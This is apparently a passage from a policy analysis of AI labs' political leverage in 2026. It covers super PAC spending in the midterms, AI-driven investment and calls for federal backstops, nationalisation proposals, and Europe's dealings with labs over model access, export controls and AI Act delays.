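The super PACs probably cared less about winning the Manhattan seat than about sending a message to other candidates. One junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, as an observer said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). A single result can't show how other candidates took the message, but the rest of the campaign gives some idea. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads criticising technology companies or AI in 136 federal and governors' races, at a cost of perhaps $60 million. It found only two ads that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The 2026 count is generous, since it includes ads that simply tied an opponent to Elon Musk or Jeff Bezos. Even so, if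 Leading the Future wanted to frighten candidates away from the subject, it failed with a great many Democrats. It may have had more success in deterring legislators from writing bills, but there is no way to count those who quietly decided not to.

Bores thought the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

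### The November results

Democrats won both houses of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle.

Leading the Future became cautious after the primaries. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. Gage lists three competitive races that it entered, backing the Republican in each, and it lost all three. Of these, it spent the most on Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina, $4.8 million by press counts or $3.2 million by the filings. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

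Public First did better, but its results followed party lines. Its Democratic candidates Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, all won. Four of the five Republicans on Gage's list lost. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who beat a Republican supported by Public First.

Predicting a Democratic win in every race, without considering AI money, would have given the right result for 12 of the 13 candidates Gage names for the two networks. The exception is Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska who kept his seat. The money may have had some effect in those races, but it was too small to show up against the swing to the Democrats.

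Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, the two groups that openly attacked the industry, opposed ten candidates between them, including the Ohio senator Jon Husted, whom both opposed. All ten lost, but nine were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. The national swing cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. However, he may have had local problems, so his defeat alone is not enough evidence that the groups' opposition made a difference.

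### Whether AI moved votes

Analysts disagree about how much voters' feelings about AI contributed to the Democrats' victory. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argued that anger over data centres contributed to it, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credited anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thought that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. But two days later, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) wrote in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and a feeling that government serves the wealthy.

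In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, a striking share for a subject that hardly featured in earlier elections. But voters can call several things major factors, and many would have chosen the same candidate anyway. The question also combined AI with data centres, which people may dislike because of their electricity bills.

The local ballot measures are better evidence, because voters could decide on data centres without choosing a party. Voters sided against the industry on 40 of 41 measures across ten states. Opponents had already organised in these places, so the country as a whole is probably less hostile. As recently as March, only about a third of Americans told the Pew Research Center that data centres do more harm than good for the environment, energy costs and local life. Still, such lopsided results suggest that the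 industry had no persuasive response to its opponents once the question reached a ballot.

This fits poorly with Lindblom's theory that voters punish politicians for losing investment, because here the voters rejected the investment themselves. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity. The labs can still threaten to build elsewhere, but a town that has just voted against a data centre would want them to.

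Public opinion on AI regulation also seems unfavourable to the labs that want to avoid it. A poll published alongside Trahan's *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. Trahan co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act and has an interest in reading the election as a demand for rules, but few candidates won in November by promising less regulation.

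### What any rich industry could buy

The cryptocurrency industry is a useful comparison because hardly anyone in government would struggle to replace its products. The industry spent $170 million on the midterms, more than twice as much as the AI super PACs. Leading the Future copied the method of Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, which built a large fund to reward allies and punish opponents in both parties.

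White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains how crypto and AI political groups make themselves look powerful. They give small amounts to candidates who are almost certain to win, then advertise their success rate. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future's 25 primary wins deserve the same suspicion. The crypto industry also spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, but he won. White thinks much of Fairshake's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of it, and they now have less reason to be afraid.

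The AI money bought nothing that required market dominance, since a bank with the same money and the same fear of new rules could have hired the same consultants. Anthropic's $40 million equaled a little more than four hours of its revenue at the rate it had reached by late November, and plenty of companies outside AI could afford as much. Elon Musk alone contributed more than $400 million. The AI money did come from market position, as Zingales's argument about market power would predict, and fear of new rules motivated the spending.

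The more distinctive feature of the AI money is that donors in the industry backed opposing sides. A threat to fund a politician's opponent is frightening only if the politician has no other source of support. When Leading the Future attacked Bores, groups linked to Anthropic spent more than twice as much defending him. Anthropic's money gives any legislator threatened by OpenAI's allies a better fallback, and the reverse is also true. The split also exists within OpenAI, where some staff gave to Dream NYC, a group allied with Public First, while the company's president was funding the other side.

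Because of this division, legislators can expect some AI money whether they vote for strict rules or loose ones, so the money gives them little reason to favor either. The labs could change that by funding a single position together, but they would first have to agree on what they want from Congress.

### Preparing for a Democratic Congress

Gold (2026) reports in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for Democratic control by the start of October, despite a warm welcome at the White House. Later that month, before the vote, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

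The labs are still spending. The jump in lobbying that POGO found came in the summer, when polls and bills were turning against the industry. Leading the Future described its work as a "multi-cycle effort" and is keeping its remaining $20 million for the 2028 election. Public First's Carson said after the vote, "We showed our might." Hashim still expects the companies to soften their opposition to regulation, because they don't want to offend the new Congress or a possible Democratic president in 2028.

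The companies may find room to negotiate, though, because the Democrats have not agreed on what to do. Irwin and colleagues point out that the winning Democrats ranged from moderates in Kansas to people who campaigned on much tougher rules. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants a cabinet-level agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence. A majority divided over how far to go will need detailed proposals, and the companies now pay several hundred lobbyists who can supply them.

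## The investment boom and the question of federal support

The new Congress will inherit an economy that depends on AI spending. Americans have put much of their savings into AI shares, and companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. Critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren fear that the labs are becoming "too big to fail", meaning their collapse would do so much damage that the government would have to rescue them. If officials believe this, the labs have structural power, because a government afraid of a crash will hesitate to pass a rule that might start one.

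### Who is spending the money

The large cloud firms do most of the building. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts combined capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at more than $400 billion in 2025 and projects more than $800 billion for 2026. For the first time, that is more cash than their operations bring in, so they are borrowing the difference. The Bank of England estimates that their AI-related bonds will exceed $305 billion this year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial Stability* (2026). The Bank puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments (such as long leases, which don't appear as debt in their accounts) at more than $4 trillion.

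The labs mostly rent their computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a twentieth of what the five companies are investing. But the labs have promised to spend far more later. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic's commitments to future computing equal about eleven years of its revenue at the late-November rate, and OpenAI's equal about fifteen years of its own. They can keep these promises only if they continue to grow quickly. The cloud firms are counting on much of this money as income, so adding it to the $4 trillion would count some spending twice. Google is both a lab and a cloud firm.

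Anthropic gained another source of money on 19 November 2026, when it listed its shares in the largest initial public offering on record. According to the Associated Press, it offered about $81 billion of shares, and its market value was roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. If Anthropic received all the proceeds, it could pay for about two years of computing at its third-quarter rate of spending. A lab that can raise this much from investors doesn't need a federal loan, at least while share prices stay high.

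### How much the economy depends on AI

In September 2025, the economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, calculated that the American economy would barely have grown in the first half of the year without investment in data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half of 2025*). The calculation removed this spending but didn't account for how much of the equipment was imported, or what else people and companies would have bought. It therefore doesn't establish that AI was keeping the country out of recession.

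A year later Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About a percentage point of that went on imports, which add nothing to American GDP. The extra demand also pushed up interest rates, which discouraged other investment, such as housing. On net, the boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

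The stock market boom that came with it had a similar effect. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute explains that people spend more as their shares gain value. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Furman estimated that the building and the rise in share prices had together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by 0.3 percentage points.

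If both booms ended, Furman's model suggests growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Any president would want to avoid that, but the harm would be much smaller than in 2008, when a financial crisis helped double American unemployment from 5% to 10% within two years. The labs' own products matter even less to the economy so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found only small effects on productivity and reported that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

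These estimates could be too low. Furman warns in a companion page, *What If?*, that the Fed's model tends to show small effects and has important limitations in dealing with the financial system. A crash would do much of its damage there. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made trouble more likely to spread. The financing is circular when, for example, a cloud firm invests in a lab that spends the money on the firm's computers. If the lab fails, the cloud firm loses both its investment and its customer.

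That month, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week, then recovered some of it. The Bank found limited damage to other markets, but thought a worse fall could force investors to sell other assets too, including government bonds.

### OpenAI asks for a backstop

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a public event that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" for financing AI infrastructure. She said loan guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing", as quoted in AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). OpenAI was planning to spend more than $1 trillion, and lenders could not be sure how long AI data centres would stay useful.

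Suppose a bank would charge OpenAI 9% on a $100 billion loan, but only 5% if the government guaranteed it. OpenAI would save $4 billion a year. The guarantee might cost the government nothing at first, but taxpayers would owe the bank up to $100 billion if OpenAI failed. Officials would have a financial reason to avoid any rule that might push OpenAI towards failure, so the guarantee would give OpenAI some of the political leverage that critics thought it already had.

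Friar withdrew the idea that evening. "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments," she wrote, as quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The next day, Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. "If we get it wrong, that's on us," he wrote, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025).

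David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had already ruled out a federal bailout. His reason, quoted in *Sam Altman says he doesn't want the government to bail out OpenAI*, was that the country had "at least 5 major frontier model companies", which implied that the others could continue if one failed. On 7 November, unnamed officials confirmed that a backstop was not being considered, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Having several suppliers later helped the Pentagon against Anthropic in the same way.

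OpenAI had already asked in writing for other kinds of help. In its March 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan, it recommended that the federal government use "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" to help companies build AI infrastructure. On 27 October, nine days before Friar's remarks, it asked the White House to extend a tax credit for semiconductor manufacturing to AI servers and data centres. It also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for companies making transformers and other electrical equipment.

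Warren treated all of this as one campaign. In a letter of 18 November to Sacks and Michael Kratsios, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she wrote that OpenAI might be trying to "entangle itself with the federal government and the broader economy" until Washington had no choice but to rescue it. She added that the loan guarantees could prop up OpenAI's data centres. That goes beyond the October request, which sought guarantees for equipment makers, though OpenAI would have benefited indirectly through faster deliveries.

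The tax credit would have been worth much more. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt data-centre campus costs about $41 billion. If all of that qualified, a 10% credit would save the owner $4.1 billion, and some of the saving would probably reach OpenAI as lower rent. Altman's denial covered only the form of help that had caused the outcry, so OpenAI was still free to pursue the tax credit.

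Warren may be right about the danger but wrong about OpenAI's motive. A company that expected its revenue to multiply would sign the same huge contracts even if it never thought about a rescue.

### What followed in 2026

OpenAI remained interested in public money after the refusal, and Warren continued to oppose giving it any. On 29 January 2026 Senator Warren's office (2026) listed the company's requests again and accused it of wanting to privatise profits while the public bore the losses. The AI Now Institute says the federal government has meanwhile made exclusive land and procurement deals with the biggest technology companies. Access to federal land could save a developer years of delay, but the institute does not estimate the deals' value, so the size of the subsidy is hard to judge.

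State governments were becoming less generous. Ohio and Virginia, which had once competed for data centres, moved to reconsider their tax incentives, as Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership*. Missouri's Republican senator Josh Hawley wanted to stop new data centres until developers agreed to pay for their own electricity and water supplies. Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, still appeared with Altman at the site of a data centre that her team said would create more than 2,500 union construction jobs. Her decision fits Lindblom's argument that politicians depend on business for jobs and investment, but other politicians evidently feared angry residents more than lost investment.

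The largest idea of the year was to move value from the labs to the public. Early in June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed placing a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI in a public wealth fund. Altman asked to meet him that week. He told Sanders that he supported public ownership in principle but could not accept 50%.

On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. His administration had already acquired 10% of the struggling chipmaker Intel. By July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to do the same, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*.

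OpenAI had discussed the idea with the White House for more than a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. The offer therefore can't have been only a reaction to voters and politicians turning against AI that summer, though one could still read it as partly an attempt to gain political protection.

### The comparison with the banks

In 2008 fear of a crash changed a decision in Congress. On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion plan to rescue the financial system, and the S&P 500 share index fell by almost 9% that day. Four days later the House passed a revised version, with dozens of members switching from no to yes.

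Banks could frighten Congress in this way because they borrow money that lenders can demand back at short notice and lend it out for years. When one fails, depositors and lenders rush to withdraw from others, and healthy businesses may be unable to borrow enough to pay their staff. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, saw no parallel with technology companies, which often fail. If a lab failed, its customers could switch to a competitor. Labs rent most of their data centres, and the chips in them would work just as well for another tenant.

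This argument was stronger in November 2025 than it is now, because cloud firms and data-centre developers have borrowed so much since. A developer that builds for one or two labs needs their rent to repay its lenders. Van Nieuwerburgh counts this dependence on a few tenants among the main risks of the boom. If OpenAI broke its contracts, the losses could reach insurers, pension funds and banks.

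But the government could contain those losses without saving OpenAI. It could support the lenders, let OpenAI's shareholders lose everything and leave Google or Anthropic to take over the computers. The cloud firms and their lenders therefore have the best claim to be too big to fail.

### Has fear of a crash changed a decision?

Structural power is hard to observe because it works best when officials drop an idea before anyone hears of it. The clearest evidence would be a case in which officials wanted a measure, dropped it because of the markets and said so. Trump is capable of such a reversal, having suspended most of his new tariffs for 90 days in April 2025 after share and bond prices fell.

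There is no equally clear example involving the labs. According to Lichtenberg, the White House repeatedly rebuffed Republican lawmakers who wanted to restrain AI companies over job losses and child safety. It may have done so because it worried about growth, but Trump also favoured deregulation for other reasons, and technology companies were among his donors. When OpenAI came closest to asking for a rescue, the administration refused within a day.

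Officials also took risks with the market that a government afraid of falling share prices would have avoided. They imposed the June export order less than two weeks after Anthropic filed to sell shares. The Commerce Department's rule on rented chips, which threatens some of Nvidia's sales, took effect on 19 November, in the same week that Nasdaq companies lost $4 trillion in market value. The department had presumably settled on the rule before prices fell, but it could have postponed it. Trump also talked of taking stakes in the labs, which would be odd if he were afraid of upsetting their investors.

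This could change as more people own shares in the labs. Before November, a fall in Anthropic's value mainly hurt venture capitalists and other technology companies. Now it can also hurt voters whose pension funds bought the shares.

### Dependence on the state

The boom also gives the government more ways to hurt a lab. A company that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing needs a steady supply of permits, power and chips, and a delay of a few months in any of these could leave it paying for capacity it cannot use. Its shareholders can also sell their stock within minutes of an unfavorable official announcement.

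jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, follows this to an extreme. The author, a former engineer at a frontier lab, imagines the government pressing Anthropic to change its models. Senior researchers leave, investors start to worry about political interference, and Anthropic can no longer raise the money for its computing contracts. Its failure would hurt the cloud firms too, so the government guarantees the contracts, but demands board seats and more classified work in return. In this "bailout trap", being too big to fail costs the company its independence.

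In the actual dispute with the Pentagon, investors did not abandon Anthropic, and it held its record share sale nine months later. But a court had blocked the measures most likely to scare investors away, so the scenario might be more realistic for a lab that lost in court or was already short of money.

Public ownership could give the government more control over the labs but make it more reluctant to use it. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government with a large stake would have a reason to make sure the labs never fail. At Anthropic's first-day value, a safety rule that cut its share price by 10% would cost the government about $9 billion if it owned 5% of the company, and $88 billion if it owned half. Owning half would also give the government the votes to change what the company does, which is why Sanders insisted on that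 figure. The 5% that Altman offered would give the public some of the profits but very little say.

Others want the state to take over completely. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it can't be left to "oligarchs". Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) rejects both government ownership and government control, and notes that every major technological revolution has produced similar demands.

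The labs' best defence against nationalisation is probably their staff. jhallard argues that a few researchers can make the difference between a leading lab and an average one, that many are already rich, and that they can easily leave. If they left after the government seized their lab, it might soon own a mediocre one. But this protects the labs as a group better than it protects any single lab. If Anthropic's researchers moved to OpenAI, the United States would still have their skills. They would have to choose between working for the state, going abroad and giving up the work only if the government took over every lab at once.

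## What leverage the labs have over foreign governments

Washington can put the labs under export orders, and Trump has talked of taking stakes in them. Few other governments have comparable powers, and none outside the United States and China has a frontier lab. In the bargaining model, such a government has a poor alternative if talks with a lab fail, and it can do little to worsen the lab's alternative. Market dominance should therefore give the labs more leverage abroad than in Washington. The European Union is a hard test of this prediction because it has no frontier lab but has a large market and a strict AI law.

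### Waiting for Mythos

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and first shared it with a small group of mostly American organisations. Within a month the model had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws in important software, according to The Next Web. Some were in systems that European banks and governments use every day, but no European institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access.

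Anthropic declined a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the company met the European Commission, the EU's executive, in San Francisco on 29 May and then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. This was only an offer, although some accounts say that the EU got Mythos at that point, about two months after the first American organisations. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 10 September, five months after the announcement, that ENISA was testing Mythos 5.

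Anthropic caused only part of this delay. After the offer, the EU had to set up secure access to the model, and the two sides spent months negotiating what ENISA could do with it. The June export order then forced Anthropic to switch Mythos 5 off. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that when the Commerce Department withdrew the order, the model was at first available again only to approved American organisations. In September, ENISA still lacked the newer Mythos 5.1, and reportedly so did Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original.

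OpenAI was much quicker to provide access. While Anthropic was still under pressure over Mythos, George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission offering access to a new OpenAI model, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

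Anthropic could make Europe wait, but there is no sign that it asked for anything in return. If it had demanded gentler treatment under EU law, OpenAI's offer would have made it easier for the Commission to refuse. The Pentagon had already benefited from the same competition between the two labs.

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, still treated the episode as a humiliation, because the EU had to ask a private American lab for permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure. That criticism was fair in June, but since 2 August the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against the developers of the most capable models, and it said it would seek access to models if necessary. It has not said whether the prospect of these powers influenced Anthropic, which had agreed to give access two months before they took effect.

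### The reaction to the export order

On 14 June, two days after the export order, a Commission spokesman said that such measures should not discriminate against partners. He called the order another example of why Europe had to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (translated from News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026), but neither she nor the spokesman threatened any response in these statements.

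National politicians were angrier. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate from President Macron's party, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, leading figures on the French and Dutch far right, joined calls for Europe to have its own AI. The Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis said that Europe needed its own models or would "face digital colonization", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The French MEP Christophe Grudler said the United States held "a real 'kill-switch'" over essential technologies.

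The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) gives two earlier examples of such a switch. In 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an order from Trump. More recently, a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services because of US sanctions. Washington had imposed those sanctions on a hostile government and one individual, whereas the June order affected every ally at once.

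The anger has produced little so far:

- *Procurement.* France said it would replace Palantir with a domestic supplier, and cited the loss of Anthropic's models. This is the clearest result, though the company that lost the business had nothing to do with the order.
- *Money.* The Commission announced a package for European chips and cloud computing in early June, before the order, so the package can't have been a response to it.
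- *Law.* The EU did not retaliate. The Commission and ENISA are preparing a blueprint for access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

The French Council wanted much more, including a preference for European suppliers in public purchasing. It thought Europe had worked hard to increase the supply of European technology but had done too little to find customers for it.

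### How exposed Europe was

*What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers a week after the order, argued that Europe was losing less than its politicians feared. It correctly predicted that Washington would soon restore access, on the grounds that the order also kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the company's own models. It also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available, that open models were only months behind, and that most European work didn't need anything better, except for some kinds of cyberdefence.

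Its other argument was that European governments depend heavily on American cloud services but had not yet embedded leading AI models deeply in public administration or critical infrastructure. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, wrote that British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5, the model that Washington switched off. But the model had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it.

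A weakness of the argument about substitutes is that the closest ones are also American. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the White House's request two weeks after the order. If Washington restricted every American lab at once, Europe would have to rely on Chinese open-weight models or on its own developers, such as France's Mistral, none of which is at the frontier.

The bargaining model helps explain why a government might hesitate to depend on such a supplier. Suppose a foreign government with a fallback of 10 and a lab with a fallback of 30 agree to share a value of 100. The government gets 40 and the lab 60. If there is a 30% chance that Washington cuts off the service and leaves both with their fallbacks, the government's expected value falls to 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 31, and the lab's falls to 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51.

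If the government then shuts down its old systems and builds its services around the model, losing access might leave it at −80 instead of 10. Its expected value from the deal falls to 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 80 = 4, less than the 10 it would have without one. The probabilities are invented, but the comparison shows that even an excellent supplier may not be worth depending on. It also shows that the risk of a cut-off costs the lab money, even if Washington never acts.

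### What Europe could withhold

AI Frontiers argues that Europe has leverage of its own, starting with sites for data centres. Anthropic was so short of computing capacity in March that it tightened limits on paying customers at peak hours. By May it had agreed to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for capacity through 2029. A lab that short of capacity would value European sites and power. But energy is expensive in Europe, planning is slow, and the EU has already scaled back its plans for large AI computing centres.

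The French Council agrees that hosting data centres may help in negotiations with Washington, but it doubts that this would prevent a cut-off. The June order supports that doubt. It bound Anthropic as a company and applied to foreign users everywhere, so moving a server to France would not have changed whom it covered.

Europe's position in chip-making looks stronger. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so every frontier lab indirectly depends on it. But a European ban on exporting those machines would damage ASML and might leave Europe short of chips. In the bargaining model, a threat that would hurt both sides equally gains nothing. AI Frontiers therefore recommends that Europe act with Japan, South Korea and other countries that the chip industry depends on. It acknowledges that these countries hardly coordinate on AI now, and that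 some rely on American military protection and so would be cautious about threatening Washington.

The labs also would not want to lose their revenue from European customers. AI Frontiers argues that this would make Washington less willing to restrict access, and points out that Nvidia was allowed to sell chips to China because the market was so important. But the revenue gives Europe leverage over the labs, which would then have to persuade Washington, and Anthropic could not prevent the June order.

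Europe has more direct leverage over the labs through the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion at its late November revenue rate, compared with a few million dollars at most per violation under the American state laws. But the EU's AI Office began enforcement with only 36 people, and the labs have far more staff to argue with it.

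The threat of a fine works only on companies that do business in Europe. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in 2025, but anyone could still download the model's weights. CEPS proposes putting legal duties on the sites that distribute weights, including GitHub and Hugging Face. Until the EU does something like this, its rules will burden American labs more than Chinese ones, and the American labs can reasonably complain about that.

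### The delays to the AI Act

A lab has openly raised the possibility of leaving Europe at least once. In May 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. The EU passed the Act in 2024 with duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI stayed. The threat was hard to believe because leaving would have meant giving up a rich market to Google and Anthropic.

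Two years later the EU started to retreat. In July 2025 the Commission publicly rejected calls to pause the Act, according to TechInformed. By November it was considering a pause, and it included one in the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to EU digital law. The European Parliament approved the changes to the AI Act on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted them on 29 June.

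| Part of the AI Act | Old date | New date | Whom it mostly binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as software for choosing job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Companies and public bodies in many industries |
| High-risk systems inside products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Manufacturers |
| Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Frontier labs and other model developers |

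CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems. HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* reports that oversight of general-purpose models stayed largely on schedule.

Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025) names Meta and Alphabet among the companies that had spent months urging a pause to the AI Act. Meta warned that Europe's approach could cut the region off from the most advanced services. The digital industry's annual spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026).

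These two campaign groups compared the Commission's proposals with the industry's own papers. In data protection law, some of the matches they found are closer than others. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies, wanted some data with the names removed to no longer count as personal data, and the Commission proposed nearly that. Google wanted to be able to refuse people's requests for their data when answering would take disproportionate effort, while the Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right of access. The campaigners themselves think insurers influenced the proposal on automated decisions more than technology companies did. The labs would probably gain most from a proposal to let companies train AI on personal data without first asking for consent, which several trade associations had requested.

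European technology groups and companies in industries as different as banking and energy joined American companies in complaining about the AI Act, according to Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025). They would have to follow the high-risk rules themselves, so they had at least as much reason as OpenAI to want a delay.

The Trump administration could make much more serious threats than any company, since no lab could threaten Ukraine's weapons supply. *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, describes European fears that Trump would start a trade war or cut off intelligence and weapons to Ukraine. Brussels had already agreed to a provisional trade deal in August 2025 because of these fears. A senior EU official also said that the Commission had been "engaging" with the administration on changes to the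 AI Act.

The EU's official, simpler explanation is that it postponed the high-risk rules to avoid legal uncertainty, because the technical standards companies needed to know how to comply were not ready. This explains the choice of which rules to delay better than American pressure does. The rules on frontier models became enforceable on time, seven weeks after Washington had cut off European users. If Washington or the labs had dictated the outcome, those would have been the obvious rules to postpone. The official explanation accounts less well for the package as a whole, because the Commission also proposed loosening data protection law and openly promoted the package as a way to make Europe more competitive.

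American pressure probably made the Commission more willing to reopen the law, and European industry made that decision easier to defend politically. The labs got little from the delay. Raposo (2026), who criticizes what she sees as overregulation in the Act, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and thinks Brussels only gave itself more time.

Trade pressure could still affect how strictly the EU enforces the rules it kept. A 36-person office can drop an investigation quietly, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it did so because it lacked staff or feared a tariff.

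### The G7 summit and the Medicare breach

In June 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the G7 leaders at their summit in France. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, wrote in *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (ThePrint, 2026) that the leaders treated the executives like peers. He compared the labs to the British East India Company, which fielded an army of 260,000 men and ruled much of India. He argued that power is zero-sum, so if executives sit as equals with elected leaders, those leaders' voters have less power.

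The seat gave the executives access that their counterparts in most industries would envy. But they were there at the leaders' invitation, and it is hard to name anything a government conceded as a result. That same month, Anthropic had to switch off two of its models because the American commerce secretary wrote it a letter. A government could not have stopped the East India Company's business that easily, because the company collected its own taxes and commanded its own soldiers.

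Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said of the export order that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be making a mistake if it did not "build out and diversify". Macron promoted a joint French and Indian effort on AI. Both leaders were looking for ways to rely less on the labs, though neither blamed them.

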